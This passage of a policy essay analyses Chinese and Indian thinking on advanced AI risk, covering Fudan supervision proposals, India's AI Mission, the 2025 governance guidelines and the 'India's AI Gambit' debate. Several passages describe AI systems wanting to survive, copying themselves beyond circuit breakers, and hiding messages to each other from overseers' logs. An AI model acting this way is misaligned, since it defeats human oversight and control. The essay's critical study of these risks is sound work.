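In a later Fudan report, *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) rely on supervision instead. They want people and machines to be bound by an "intelligent contract". The system would continuously compare its prediction errors with those of a well-calibrated reference model and add up the differences. A total above a set threshold would be treated as a sign of moral difficulty. A second module would look for contradictory orders, such as to break down a door to rescue someone and to respect private property. Ordinary logic cannot handle a statement that is both true and false, so the module uses a four-valued logic that includes "both" as a value. It would mark the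 conflict, suspend action and send the case to a committee of philosophers, lawyers, AI scientists and members of the public.

Surprise is a poor measure of moral difficulty. An unfamiliar dialect could trigger the alarm, while an injustice that was common in the training data might not. A system that met the report's target of catching more than 90% of conflicts could still miss nearly one in ten, which is a lot if a single mistake can be catastrophic. The arrangement also has the same weakness as the shutdown proposal, because it works only if the machine actually suspends itself. The philosopher Zhao Tingyang, who recommended Yang's book, added that all the strategies "may prove ineffective".

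### What the laboratory heads propose

Huang Tiejun and Zhou Bowen are better placed than the philosophers to try out their ideas. Huang chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, one of the first Chinese organisations to develop large language models. He signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on the largest models, but has since said that one shouldn't blunt a spear for being too sharp and should build stronger shields instead. Logogram observes, however, that his academy hasn't produced much safety research. The 2021 paper he co-wrote presents evolutionary algorithms as a feasible way to give AGI human values, but in the next paragraph describes this as extremely difficult.

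Huang's forecasts have changed less. He has long expected AGI around 2045, far later than *AI 2027* does, and he is more hopeful than his signature on the letter suggests. He imagines AGI as the guardian of civilisation, expanding into space while people look after the earth.

Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, has proposed a "45-degree law", under which progress should follow the diagonal of a graph with capability on one axis and safety on the other. The law is clear enough as a complaint that safety is neglected, but it can't work as a measurement because capability and safety have no common unit, and stretching either axis changes the angle. Equal progress might also be too little if each gain in capability needs a larger gain in safety than the one before. Logogram credits Zhou's laboratory with much of China's best work on testing for dangerous capabilities. It is less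 positive about SafeWork-R1, a model that Zhou presents as safe by design, because the training closely resembles the standard methods.

Zhang Bo doubts that safety and capability can simply advance together. He thinks a machine can't become intelligent without some freedom, so nobody can make it completely obedient. In 2022 he remarked that people had expected to lose control only when machines approached human intelligence, but had already lost it with very crude ones. He meant neural networks that fail in ways their makers can't predict, not machines that resist shutdown. Zhang is chief scientist of a company that sells AI security, so he has a commercial reason to stress the problem.

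### Di Dongsheng's bubble

Di Dongsheng, a political economist at Renmin University in Beijing, thinks the Americans are pursuing a superintelligence that may never arrive. In *China's AI Strategy* (Di, 2025), he compares them to Daoists who seek immortality and expect a language model to become a god in a moment of enlightenment. He writes that the Chinese don't believe in gods and train AI like a craftsman, one trade at a time. He suspects that AI's abilities will keep approaching superintelligence without reaching it. Investors may at some point notice this, and he expects the American "AI bubble" to burst between 2026 and 2030, after a final mania. He advises investors to move into gold, silver and Chinese cash.

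Di's comparison with the dot-com crash weakens his argument, because the internet transformed the economy even after the Nasdaq index fell by more than 70%. A crash would show that investors had paid too much, or too early, but it would be little evidence of how capable AI can become. Di also cites some firms' finding that programmers were less efficient with AI, which quickly became outdated.

Di's predictions about society are hard to reconcile with his doubts about the technology. He expects AI to destroy jobs without creating many new ones, robots to build and repair other robots, and employment to become a privilege. He predicts that humanity will divide into a healthy, long-lived group that controls AI and a poor group that AI controls, living inside an illusion designed for them. Governments will pay off whichever groups make the most trouble. An AI that could do all this would be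 AGI, so Di is predicting many of the consequences of the American goal he rejects.

Di borrows Mao Zedong's phrase about encircling the cities from the countryside to describe his strategy for China. More than six billion people live outside China and the United States, and Di thinks the country whose AI gains their data and business will win in the long run. He wants Beijing to use subsidies, loans and diplomatic pressure to spread Chinese AI abroad, "even at a loss if necessary". This seems inconsistent with his praise for Chinese companies that, unlike American ones, aim at profit from the start. He also attributes China's strength in algorithms to an innate ethnic talent for mathematics, but offers little evidence beyond photographs of Olympiad winners and research teams.

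### Who benefits from a warning

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Geoffrey Hinton warned again that machines might take over. *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC* (Jin and Qian, 2025) quotes him as saying that AI agents will want to survive and to achieve the goals people give them. Dong Ting of Tsinghua University observed that officials and scientists from rival countries all nodded, then went home and continued to compete. *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (Dong, 2025) attributes this to competition between countries over the definition of AI risk itself. In Dong's account, American talk of existential risk from frontier models makes Silicon Valley both the source of the danger and an indispensable partner in controlling it, while European talk of trustworthy AI suits Europe's strength in regulation. Dong also includes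 China's description of safety as a "global public good", as a challenge to Western dominance.

As with American lobbying over the race to AGI, this explains why a claim spreads but doesn't show whether it is true. Dong grants that calling risk "constructed" doesn't make it unreal, but still concludes that the world doesn't need a single framework and should let different systems of governance compete and learn from each other. Such competition works when a mistake harms only the country that made it, as with a bad rule on algorithmic hiring. If Hinton is right, the most careless country could cause a disaster that no country would survive to learn from.

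Xiao Qian, vice-dean of Tsinghua's institute for international AI governance, lists loss of control alongside cyberattacks, biological misuse, military instability and global inequality. In *Beyond the AI race* (2026), Xiao argues that AI's success should be judged partly by whether it narrows the gap between rich and poor countries, and many governments would agree. The article is less convincing when it contrasts countries that treat AI as a strategic asset with a China that shares it as a public good, citing 5,000 training places for developing countries. Di recommends similar help for developing countries but describes it as a land grab.

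### Chinese philosophy and foreign authorities

The *Minority Report* traces the history of superintelligence mostly through foreign thinkers, from the British mathematician I. J. Good, who described the intelligence explosion in the 1960s, through Nick Bostrom's 2014 book to Bengio. Yang agrees with Good that the first superintelligent machine would be humanity's last invention, and he draws on Hinton for the danger of extinction. But he doesn't really answer Bostrom's point that a machine could harm people while pursuing some other goal, without being hostile to them. His "autonomous logic" comes close, but his contract rests partly on the assumption that people and machines have no essential reason to hurt each other.

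Yang's philosophical sources are largely European too. The articles and reports draw on Heidegger, Kierkegaard, Hobbes, Goethe and the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk. The main Chinese influence is the living philosopher Zhao Tingyang. Yang revises Zhao's idea that AI brings an "upgrading of being", calling it a "leap" instead. Older Chinese ideas appear mostly in descriptions of the desired outcome. Yang's book looks to the unity of humanity and nature, the ideal of the sage, and a "Fenggu Agent", named after a classical term for vigour and backbone in writing. Wang Qian (2026) wants the Way (*dao*) to guide technique, and Chen's *AI 时代的数智治理* (2025) offers "Eastern wisdom" as a balance to modern anxiety. These ideas help describe what kind of machine would be welcome, but give little guidance on how to make one behave that way.

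Some Chinese scientists helped to write the Anglo-American account of advanced AI. Andrew Yao, Zhang Yaqin and Xue Lan, all of Tsinghua, co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), which warned in the American journal *Science* of an irreversible loss of human control.

### Influence, and the missing state

Several of these scholars are close to people in power, but no public evidence links a particular policy to any of them. The translators' profile of Di says he often meets officials from the state planning commission and the foreign and industry ministries, but his essay appeared a month after the AI Plus plan and partly describes existing policy. Wang Weiguang sits on the standing committee of China's main political advisory body. Huang and his co-authors wrote their 2021 paper for a consulting project of the Chinese Academy of Engineering.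 Yang's 2026 report lists an adviser from a national standards institute, and Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance released it at the Shanghai conference on the day Xi Jinping opened the event. Zeng's interview came ten months before the *Qiushi* article on human survival. He may have helped make that article possible, or editors may only have become more willing to print such warnings.

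Logogram argues more modestly that because scientists such as Huang, Zhou and Zhang speak mainly in Chinese to Chinese audiences, they shape what the public and officials hear about AI and are unlikely to be performing for foreigners. This applies less to Dong and Xiao, who wrote for *China Daily*, the state's English-language newspaper.

These writers seldom discuss a superintelligence that works perfectly for a government that abuses it. Yang and colleagues apply Hobbes's *Leviathan*, a book about the power of the state, to multinational technology companies. They want citizens to be able to blame and challenge those companies, while the stated purpose of their work on ethics is to make China strong in science and technology. Yang's shutdown principle has a similar gap, because it requires the machine to obey people who order it to stop but doesn't specify what it should do when a ruler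 orders it to carry on.

Logogram notes that prudent Chinese scholars keep quiet about beliefs that conflict with the Party's line. Di comes closest to breaking this silence. He writes that the gap between the lives of AI's controllers and the controlled shows whether a country's socialism is real or a sham, but he doesn't say which countries would pass this test.

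## India's official view: "AI for All" and the 2025 governance guidelines

Indian officials hardly mention superintelligence, while Chinese scholars argue about whether it will arrive and who could stop it. In the future that Indian official documents describe, India is a developed country by 2047, the centenary of its independence. People use AI in rural clinics, on farms and in schools, in whatever language they speak, and no foreign company or government can cut off their access. Wide use of AI has been official policy since 2018. Independence from foreign suppliers became a central aim later, and it is much harder to achieve because India doesn't make the chips that advanced AI needs.

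### A "garage" for the developing world

The policy began in 2018 with the *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, which the government's policy think tank, NITI Aayog, gave the slogan "#AIforAll". The strategy conceded that India was some way from producing pioneering AI of its own. It proposed that India use its advantage as a late mover and adapt technology that others had developed, while Indian research centres built up deeper skills. Products that worked in India could then go to other developing countries, for which India would be the "AI Garage". A tool for spotting tuberculosis early, for example, could move from India to Southeast Asia or Africa.

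NITI Aayog chose to concentrate on health, agriculture, education, cities and transport because it thought private companies alone would not deliver what society needed there. McKinsey had ranked agriculture in the bottom third of 19 sectors for the value AI could create, which helps explain why investors stayed away. India also had only 0.76 doctors per 1,000 people, while the World Health Organization recommends one. Software that can do only part of a doctor's job is still useful where there is no doctor, so a strategy that starts from shortages like these does not depend much on AGI.

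The strategy defines general AI and superintelligence in a short technical primer. According to the primer, most experts thought general AI was "a long way off", and superintelligence would be AI that surpasses human intelligence, "if it ever does". It advises readers to think instead of "AI + X", an existing process with AI added. This outlook was common in 2018, years before ChatGPT. The forecast that AI would add 1.3 percentage points to India's annual growth by 2035 came from Accenture, a consultancy that sells AI projects and helped to produce the strategy. The Centre for Internet & Society, an Indian research group, objected in its response, *NITI Aayog Discussion Paper*, that the strategy left out defence, although India was chairing international talks on autonomous weapons that year.

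### What the IndiaAI Mission pays for

In March 2024 the cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, with about 104 billion rupees ($1.25 billion) over five years. In a report on AI in finance, a committee of the Reserve Bank of India (2025), the central bank, compared this with $47.5 billion for China. The comparison is unfair to India, because the Chinese sum is a semiconductor fund and India pays for chip factories from another budget. But even a single Chinese company, Zhipu, had raised more than the Mission's budget.

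Much of the money subsidises access to graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models. By the end of August 2025 the Mission offered 38,231 GPUs to start-ups, researchers and developers at reduced prices, and the government has set a target of 100,000. Officials were also building a secure cluster of 3,000 GPUs for "sovereign and strategic applications". Four start-ups received support in the first phase to build Indian foundation models, which are large models that other developers can adapt. This support covered up to a quarter of their computing costs, 40% of it as grants and 60% in return for equity.

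By August 2026 the government had selected 20 proposals for Indian models, 12 for large multimodal models, which handle more than text, and eight for small language models. The news agency ANI, in *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026), also reported 237 projects with 9.3 million hours of subsidised GPU time in total. That averages about 39,000 hours per project, or 64 GPUs running for less than a month. This amount is enough to adapt an existing model or train a small one, but not to train a frontier model.

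Small models may be enough for the purpose officials mention most often, serving people in their own languages. An assistant that tells a farmer about pests in her own language doesn't need to be good at advanced mathematics. Many Indians who don't read English could talk to a voice assistant, and foreign companies have less reason to get the smaller Indian languages right.

The state is also taking small shares in the companies it helps. The Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* reported that the government would receive 1–2% of Sarvam, which builds models for Indian languages, in connection with subsidised computing. The start-up's latest funding round valued it at $1.5 billion. A stake that small gives the government little control, so a "sovereign" model here is Indian rather than state-run.

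### Seven principles from a central bank

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology released the *India AI Governance Guidelines* on 5 November 2025. A committee chaired by Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, drafted the guidelines. They are not a law, and the committee thought India did not yet need a separate law on AI.

The committee organised the Guidelines around seven principles, or *sutras* (Sanskrit for short sayings). These are trust; people first; innovation over restraint; fairness and equity; accountability; "understandable by design"; and safety, resilience and sustainability. All seven come from a report on AI in finance that the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, published on 13 August. Four people, including Ravindran, sat on both committees, so the second committee's adoption of the principles is not independent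 support for them.

The principles favour innovation, which is less risky in banking because a powerful regulator can inspect the banks. The central bank's committee also attached 26 recommendations to its principles, including AI policies approved by each bank's board, wider audits and incident reporting. Ravindran's committee applied the same principles to the whole economy, where, as it acknowledged, no single regulator is responsible for emerging technologies.

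The committee explains "innovation over restraint" as a preference for responsible innovation over "cautionary restraint", all other things being equal. Taken literally, the principle only decides between otherwise equal options, so it wouldn't apply if a model might help someone attack the power grid. In practice it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a restriction, and the committee wants that proof to be "empirical evidence of harm", which a national database of AI incidents would help to supply. This standard suits deepfakes, which already have many victims, much better than a disaster that might happen only once. The Centre for Internet & Society had raised a related objection to an earlier draft, pointing out that an incident database records harm after the event and that officials should also assess risks before deployment.

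The Press Information Bureau (2025), the government's press office, reports that at the launch the principal scientific adviser, Ajay Kumar Sood, named "Do No Harm" as the core principle of India's framework. It isn't one of the guidelines' seven principles, and a regulator who applied it strictly would have to restrain a good deal of innovation.

### Six risks and the meaning of lost control

The committee lists six categories of risk:

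- malicious use, such as deepfakes and poisoned training data
- bias and discrimination
- failures of transparency
- systemic risks
- loss of control
- threats to national security, from disinformation to lethal autonomous weapons

The committee doesn't rank the risks, but it sounds most urgent about deepfakes, which it calls "a growing menace to society", and it asks for special protection for women and children. It also warns that AI that reads medical scans could reveal the sex of a foetus and so help parents to abort girls, a particular problem in India. It wants the law against sex selection reviewed with this in mind.

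The Guidelines use "systemic risk" in an unusual sense, to mean disruption to the supply of AI caused by market concentration, geopolitical instability or changes in regulation. In EU law, the term refers to large-scale danger arising from the most capable models.

The committee warns that AI systems "can evolve in ways that are difficult to fully predict" and that losing control of them could disrupt public order and safety. It recommends that people be able to review and override AI at critical decision points. Where machines act too fast for this, as in high-speed share trading, it suggests automatic limits such as circuit breakers. It also recommends regular testing, monitoring and audit trails in critical sectors. The committee uses firmer language here than in most of the document, recommending that the government "require" human oversight in sensitive sectors.

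These measures would help with most of the accidents India is likely to see soon. A circuit breaker works in share trading because the exchange runs the market and can stop it. A circuit breaker for AI, like the emergency controls in TC260's first framework, would do little about a system that copied itself elsewhere, a possibility the Indian committee doesn't mention.

The committee comes closer to the Anglo-American worry in a passage on foresight. It suggests that advanced systems might create "covert protocols", work together and cause "disruptive loss of control". It again proposes monitoring, audit trails and human decisions at critical points, but an official reading the logs might learn little if the systems hid their messages to each other. The committee also recommends scenario planning and simulation exercises, which could expose this weakness.

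### What developers have to do

Developers must obey existing Indian law and be able to show that they do. Most other measures are voluntary for now. The committee asks developers to adopt codes and standards, publish reports on the risks their systems pose to people in India, and explore technical safeguards such as automatic bias detection. It also recommends requiring every organisation that deploys AI to have a channel for complaints. Companies that cooperate might get access to regulatory test environments, official certificates or technical help. The committee says regulators should avoid licences and mandatory approvals unless they are necessary. The Guidelines do not require developers of very capable models to test them for dangerous abilities before release, though the committee expects some voluntary measures to become binding as the industry matures.

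The earlier draft, which a subcommittee published in January 2025, was already fairly permissive. It drew more than 2,500 submissions in a consultation that, according to IndiaAI, ended on 27 February. *India's new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025), a news report, called the final text a "significantly changed revision". The final text kept the incident database, the voluntary commitments and the plan for a body to coordinate ministries, but the principles changed more. The subcommittee had drawn on the principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and Storyboard18 reported the subcommittee's view that regulation should aim to minimise the risk of harm. The final text used the central bank's list, which made encouraging innovation a principle in its own right.

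The subcommittee had also proposed baseline commitments for "high capability/widely deployed systems", according to comments by the Centre for Internet & Society. Ravindran's committee instead based the voluntary duties mostly on how a system is used, with more for health and finance than for low-risk applications. Few duties would therefore apply to a frontier model used for something harmless, whatever else it could do. However, an annex gives the G7's code of conduct for developers of advanced AI as an example of a voluntary commitment.

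Deepfakes soon became an exception to India's light-touch approach to regulation. By February 2026 the government had amended its binding rules for online platforms to cover AI-generated content, with shorter deadlines for removing it. The Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a policy summary issued just before the AI summit in New Delhi, lists the change. The government was evidently willing to impose duties once a harm was common and visible.

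### Identity and payments as a model for AI

Indian officials often explain their plans for AI by pointing to digital public infrastructure, the digital systems on which other services run. Aadhaar gives residents an identity number linked to their fingerprints and irises. The Unified Payments Interface (UPI) lets them send money instantly between accounts at different banks. Public bodies provide these systems, and private companies compete to offer services on them. S. Krishnan, the ministry's senior civil servant, writes in his foreword to the Guidelines that other countries could copy this model, and that AI will power the next generation of public goods.

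Officials also like the model as a way to regulate. In what the committee calls a "techno-legal" approach, engineers build a legal rule into a system so that it is hard to break. India's financial sector does this for data sharing, using a digital consent token that carries a customer's permission for one institution to share her data with another. The committee considers a similar design for data used to train AI. It concedes that the privacy technology can make models perform worse, and that consent at the training stage does little to govern what a model does afterwards.

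The analogy with identity and payments works well for *delivering* AI. If a farmer already has a digital identity and a bank account, an AI service can verify who she is, advise her and arrange a payment without its developer having to build identity or payment systems.

India's approach to digital payments and identity works much less well for making AI. A payment system passes small messages between ordinary computers under agreed rules, so India can build one at home at modest cost. It becomes more useful as more people join, and the state can encourage them to join by paying benefits through it. A frontier model needs a huge number of scarce, imported chips and a lot of capital, and it may fall behind within months. An Indian chatbot must also compete with American and Chinese ones on the same phone, whereas a national identity system has no foreign competitor.

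A defender of the official view could reply that India doesn't need to be at the frontier. If running costs keep falling as fast as MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate, a country that waits two years pays roughly a hundredth of the price for the same quality. This is the late-mover's advantage that NITI Aayog described. It depends on foreign companies continuing to sell or give away models close to their best, and on a two-year lag remaining tolerable. Anyone who expects an intelligence explosion will doubt the second condition. The government's talk of "strategic autonomy" suggests that it doesn't entirely trust the suppliers.

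The Centre for Internet & Society warned that a digital-first approach to government could exclude many Indians, because literacy and internet access are lower in India than in the countries behind the OECD principles. It cited a scheme in Andhra Pradesh that recorded land ownership on a blockchain with some success, but weakened local institutions and excluded marginalised people.

In February 2026 the Press Information Bureau described India's ambition as building "the full AI stack", meaning every layer of technology that AI depends on. Chips are the hardest layer. In July the cabinet approved 1.27 trillion rupees for the second phase of India's semiconductor programme, according to Business Today's *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0 with budget outlay of ₹1.27 lakh crore* (2026). That is about twelve times the budget of the IndiaAI Mission. In June, *₹1.25 Lakh Crore Outlay for India Semiconductor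 Mission 2.0* (2026), by the news agency IANS, reported that the goal is to meet 75% of India's demand for chips by 2030. At that time, the government had approved ten plants and one pilot line was running.

Meeting the target would not make India independent in AI, because it covers chips in general. A country can meet most of its demand with the simpler chips used in cars and appliances and still import every AI processor. For now, AI sovereignty in official practice means Indian data, Indian services and some Indian models, running in India on chips designed abroad.

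### AGI, jobs and biological weapons

The Guidelines don't mention AGI by name. They come closest in the introduction, where the committee notes that some experts "speculate" that AI will outperform people in communication, scientific research and creative work within ten years. It asks what this would mean for governance but never directly answers. Its source is a large survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, in which AI researchers' combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every possible task by 2047. The committee mentions 2047 only as the year by which the government wants India to be a developed country, and it divides its action plan into short, medium and long terms without specifying years.

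The Reserve Bank of India's committee was less hesitant about what AI could already do. Citing Stanford's AI Index, its report states that AI outperforms people in nearly all tested domains and that complex reasoning is the last major frontier. It then discusses lending, fraud and customer service.

Ravindran's committee writes that wide adoption of AI can raise productivity and create jobs, and it wants the AI Safety Institute, a recently created body for research and testing, to study the effects on labour. The committee doesn't discuss India's software and outsourcing companies, which employ more than five million people, many of them doing coding and customer support work that AI now does well. NITI Aayog was more open about disruption in 2018. It repeated a forecast that by 2022 about 46% of the workforce would have new kinds of jobs or need radically different skills, and it suggested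 that labelling data for AI could employ some of the people displaced by automation. It also hoped that Indian technology companies would sell AI services to the world.

That hope may be one reason for the omission in 2025, since officials would find it awkward to say that the technology they were promoting was likely to harm a leading export industry. The committee may also have thought that labour policy was someone else's responsibility.

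Its failure to mention biological weapons is harder to explain by the type of document. The committee discusses autonomous weapons and the protection of nuclear plants, so it could have included the risk of AI helping someone make a pathogen, as TC260 had done a year earlier. It refers to biotechnology only as another technology that can do good or harm. The national-security category is broad enough to cover biological misuse, so officials could add it without changing the framework, as some Indian critics worried about extreme risks would like. But under a policy of waiting for evidence of harm, they might not add it until after the first attack.

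## The report "India's AI Gambit" and the Indian dispute over extreme risks

Some Indian strategists want the government to take AI-assisted biological weapons seriously before an attack happens. Waslekar, Futehally and Kutty (2026) published *India's AI Gambit* in January, a month before New Delhi hosted an international AI summit. They wrote it for the Strategic Foresight Group, a Mumbai think tank that works on terrorism, disarmament and existential risks. They want India to keep its policy of "AI for All" and add "AI for Sovereignty, Science and Security". Other Indian researchers think the more urgent problems are villages without access to AI, biased data and dependence on foreign suppliers.

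Pankaj Saran, a former deputy national security adviser who now runs the think tank NatStrat, wrote the foreword to "India's AI Gambit". His support shows that the subject interests former senior officials in India's security establishment, but his foreword is more cautious than the report itself. The report calls for compulsory national security reports on all AI models, while Saran wrote only that such reports on advanced AI "may not be out of place".

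### Human and national sovereignty

Waslekar and colleagues write that AI investors in the United States and China want to speed up scientific discovery and fear the loss of human sovereignty, with the Industrial Revolution as their point of reference. Indian policymakers, they say, look back to India's own digital revolution and want economic development. They fear the loss of national sovereignty because Indian applications run on foreign chips and models.

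This describes Indian policy well but Chinese policy badly. The State Council's AI Plus plan, like Indian policy, is mostly about adoption, and China's safety framework lists both foreign export restrictions and loss of control as risks, so Chinese officials have both fears. The claim about the United States is also doubtful. The three authors themselves report that Peter Thiel and other technology leaders close to Donald Trump want no constraints on AI, even at the risk of extreme danger to humanity, and that Trump's administration doesn't believe in measures against existential risk. If so, many powerful Americans are not very worried about human sovereignty.

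*India's AI Gambit* is more persuasive when it argues that the two fears are connected. It warns that India could lose access in a crisis if a few foreign companies or states control the most powerful models. Five months later, something close to this happened. Lalitagauri Kulkarni's Business Standard column *Time to evaluate AI's risks to institutions amid growing strategic concerns* (2026) recounts how the United States imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models in June, requiring the company to restrict access by foreign nationals. Anthropic suspended access altogether, then restored it less than two weeks later to more than 100 trusted American companies and institutions. American officials acted on national security grounds, so their worry about a dangerous technology caused a supply problem for everyone else.

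The episode also weakens the case for bargaining power, the report's main remedy for dependence. "India's AI Gambit" argues that 900 million Indian customers allow the country to set terms, and cites how Apple, Dell and Lenovo sped up local assembly after India required licences for laptop imports in 2023. Companies will change a good deal to keep a large market, but the threat of losing Indian customers is of little use when the supplier's own government has forbidden the sale.

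### The chip gap and a mathematics model

The report gives India 38,000 GPUs "of H100 level" in late 2025, against 850,000 in the United States and 110,000 in China, but cites no source. The H100 was a leading Nvidia chip of 2022. The American figure is probably much too low, because Mark Zuckerberg said in January 2024 that Meta alone would have computing power equal to almost 600,000 H100s by the end of that year. The real gap is therefore likely to be wider than these figures suggest, which makes the report's proposal to at least double India's stock by 2028 look modest. The government's target of 100,000 is more ambitious, and its deadline is the end of 2026, according to Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India.

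The report's spending estimates show a similar gap. India might raise about $20 billion from public and private sources over five years, while China might invest $350 billion and the United States about $1 trillion. South Korea, which has less than 4% of India's population, plans to spend $147 billion.

Waslekar and colleagues reply that scientific AI doesn't necessarily need huge sums. Their best Indian example is Fathom-R1-14B, a mathematical reasoning model from the Mumbai company Fractal. In the introduction they write that it "outperformed OpenAI and DeepSeek models" in contest mathematics, but a later chapter makes clear that the comparison was with small models, such as OpenAI's o1-mini, and that Fathom does not surpass the full DeepSeek-R1. Fractal built Fathom from a smaller DeepSeek model, which was based on Alibaba's Qwen. The final training cost only about $499 because Chinese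 companies had already paid for the earlier training.

Fathom shows that Indian engineers can cheaply improve a good foreign model, which is useful but doesn't make India independent of foreign models. "India's AI Gambit" also has a connection to Fractal, the company behind Fathom, whose chief executive spoke at a July 2025 discussion that the report acknowledges as an important source of ideas. The report's foreign examples are no stronger. It cites a South Korean start-up that intends its model to generate original research ideas, but reports only $3.6 million in early funding and no discoveries.

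### Engineered pathogens and security reports

The most alarming risk in "India's AI Gambit" is that terrorists could use AI to design biological or chemical weapons. Foreign-sponsored groups have usually had to smuggle people and materials into India, but the report argues that with AI's help they would no longer need to cross the border. India's crowded cities, thin rural health services and porous borders would help an engineered disease spread, and an outbreak in Kashmir, the north-east or Delhi could overwhelm hospitals and cause national panic.

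Part of this argument goes too far, because somebody would still have to obtain the materials, make the pathogen and release it, either in India or close enough for infected travellers to bring it in. "India's AI Gambit" refers to "recent experiments in the West" without naming any, and it doesn't estimate how much of the work AI could take over. Its point about India's vulnerability is stronger. An outbreak that Germany could contain might kill far more people in India, where doctors are scarce, so even a small increase in the chance of an attack should matter more to India than to Germany.

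"India's AI Gambit" says less about superintelligence. It cites an unnamed business leader who argued that India should prepare even if the chance of AGI by 2030 is only 10%. Some Indian commentators say that humanity learned to manage fire and nuclear energy, and the report answers them by listing wildfires, Chernobyl, Fukushima and Covid-19. These disasters show that people manage dangerous things badly, but humanity survived all of them and could learn from its mistakes. The case for acting early depends on a disaster that would leave no chance to try again. The report takes this view of runaway AI and says that prevention is the only cure.

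"India's AI Gambit" proposes that India classify every AI system as an operational, systemic or existential risk, and require a national security impact report on every model built in India or imported. A new foresight unit inside the National Security Council would monitor extreme threats, and the Council would run exercises on AI-enabled bioweapons, cyberattacks and autonomous escalation. Parliament, which has not yet debated the strategy, would debate all of it.

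"India's AI Gambit" is carelessly drafted. A later chapter replaces the "existential" class of risks with "totally unacceptable" ones, which include any system capable of deception. Today's language models can deceive people, so an official who applied this literally could ban nearly all of them. The report asks the government to amend the Digital India Act, which it describes elsewhere as a proposal that nobody has yet introduced in Parliament. It also compares India unfavourably with an American executive order on AI that Trump had revoked a year earlier.

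The impact reports have a more basic problem. A terrorist can download an open-weight model from anywhere without filing a report, so the requirement would mainly affect hospitals, banks and start-ups that use models openly. The paper's better proposal against terrorism is to press for an international agreement that companies must keep abilities that would help terrorists out of their models, which it expects the United States, the EU and China to support. The foresight unit is also easy to defend, since it would cost little and burden nobody.

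### Who says that extreme risks are a distraction

Waslekar and colleagues write that Indian scholars often argue that discussing extreme risks could divert attention from access, affordability and data sovereignty. They name nobody in that passage, but later quote several researchers, who hold rather different views.

Sundaraparipurnan Narayanan, founder of the group AI and Tech Ethics, comes closest to the position they describe. He predicts that "the existential risk framing will never be central to India's discourse", because India's dangers are biased data, misuse of surveillance, opaque government and fragile supply chains. Jai Asundi, head of the research centre CSTEP, doubts that AI's benefits will reach all Indians, "simply because not everyone can access it". Someone could accept this argument about fairness and still fear engineered pathogens.

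Two of the others teach at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. Srinivasa Chakravarthy compares AI with nuclear energy: "The threat is still there. But we are still there, too!" This is weak comfort, because only survivors can make the argument. Mitesh Khapra says "sometimes we over-worry", but he was talking about bias in language models, not catastrophe. His view is a problem for the other sceptics, because bias is one of the present harms they want officials to focus on.

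"India's AI Gambit" concludes that India's policymakers are more forward-looking than its scientists, because the government's 2025 guidelines mention loss of control. But Ravindran, who chaired the committee that drafted those guidelines, is a scientist at the Madras institute.

*Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, an essay by Singh and Vale, then doctoral researchers in Edinburgh and Leiden, develops the objection further. They argue that whether a risk is existential depends on how exposed and vulnerable a society is, as well as on the nature of the threat. Poorer societies could therefore face existential risks "not originating from world-destroying superintelligent AI". This uses "existential" more broadly than most writers on AI risk do, and readers who don't notice the change will think the two sides disagree more than they do. Waslekar and colleagues, on the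 other side of the dispute, use the same reasoning about vulnerability to argue that India should fear a pathogen more than richer countries do.

Other sceptics make their own proposals. In a paper on India's AI governance framework, the Indian think tank SPRF (2025) calls for "data sovereignty, epistemic inclusion, and historical redress" instead of just adapting global models to India. *Epistemic inclusion* means that people whom colonial rule excluded would help decide what counts as knowledge in an AI system. Policy Circle's *AI hype risks misguided policy choices for India* adopts Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as a normal technology. But it also calls for rules limiting how far companies may automate, and cites a survey suggesting that automation threatens 68% of Indian white-collar jobs within five years. If the survey is right, AI would be spreading much faster than electricity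 did.

Carnegie India's six essays also put diffusion first, but more mildly, and none is about AGI. Nidhi Singh writes in the introduction that the Delhi summit established the spread of AI to poor and remote users as a legitimate aim of international cooperation, not something "to be addressed after the questions of safety". She says development shouldn't have to wait until extreme risks are dealt with, but she doesn't call those risks imaginary.

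### Whether the two concerns compete

A small team that studied extreme risks would take almost nothing from farmers or start-ups. If it received one per cent of the IndiaAI Mission's five-year budget, that would be about a billion rupees, or $12.5 million. According to Waslekar and colleagues, the Mission's users pay 65 rupees an hour for a GPU, about a quarter of the international rate. At the international rate, a billion rupees would buy about four million hours, enough to run India's 38,000 GPUs for a little over four days. The expensive proposals in *India's AI Gambit* are for more GPUs and chip factories, which many of the sceptics who worry about dependence also want.

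Attention is harder to measure, but it doesn't seem to be fixed. The AI Now Institute (2026), an American research group that is very critical of the AI industry, notes that Britain's 2023 summit on existential risks ended up provoking a heated debate about existing harms rather than diverting attention from them. But ministers' time is more limited than public attention, and so is the supply of people in India who can test an advanced model.

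The main conflict is over access to AI. "India's AI Gambit" calls for "strict entry barriers" for models that pose even a distant risk of out-of-control behaviour or large-scale manipulation. Most Indian services depend on foreign models, so applying this strictly would make AI scarcer and more expensive, and a start-up with a small model for farmers would have to pay for a national security report. The sceptics are right that precautions against extreme risks could hurt poor users. India could avoid most of the harm by applying the rules only to the most capable models.

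Urvashi Aneja, who founded the research group Digital Futures Lab, offers a way to serve both sides. In *An intelligent way to ensure AI sovereignty* (Aneja, 2026), she argues that India's opportunity is to make AI useful rather than to win the race to the most advanced model. But she thinks officials measure usefulness badly, by counting users, sectors and languages without finding out whether the systems work or what harm they do. She also worries that nearly all of India's specialised models are built on models from a handful of American laboratories. Independent evaluation would help with both problems, because a country that can test models can set conditions for accepting them. "Sovereignty in AI need not mean building the models", she writes. The Indian state buys so much AI that it could raise standards simply by requiring tests before purchase.

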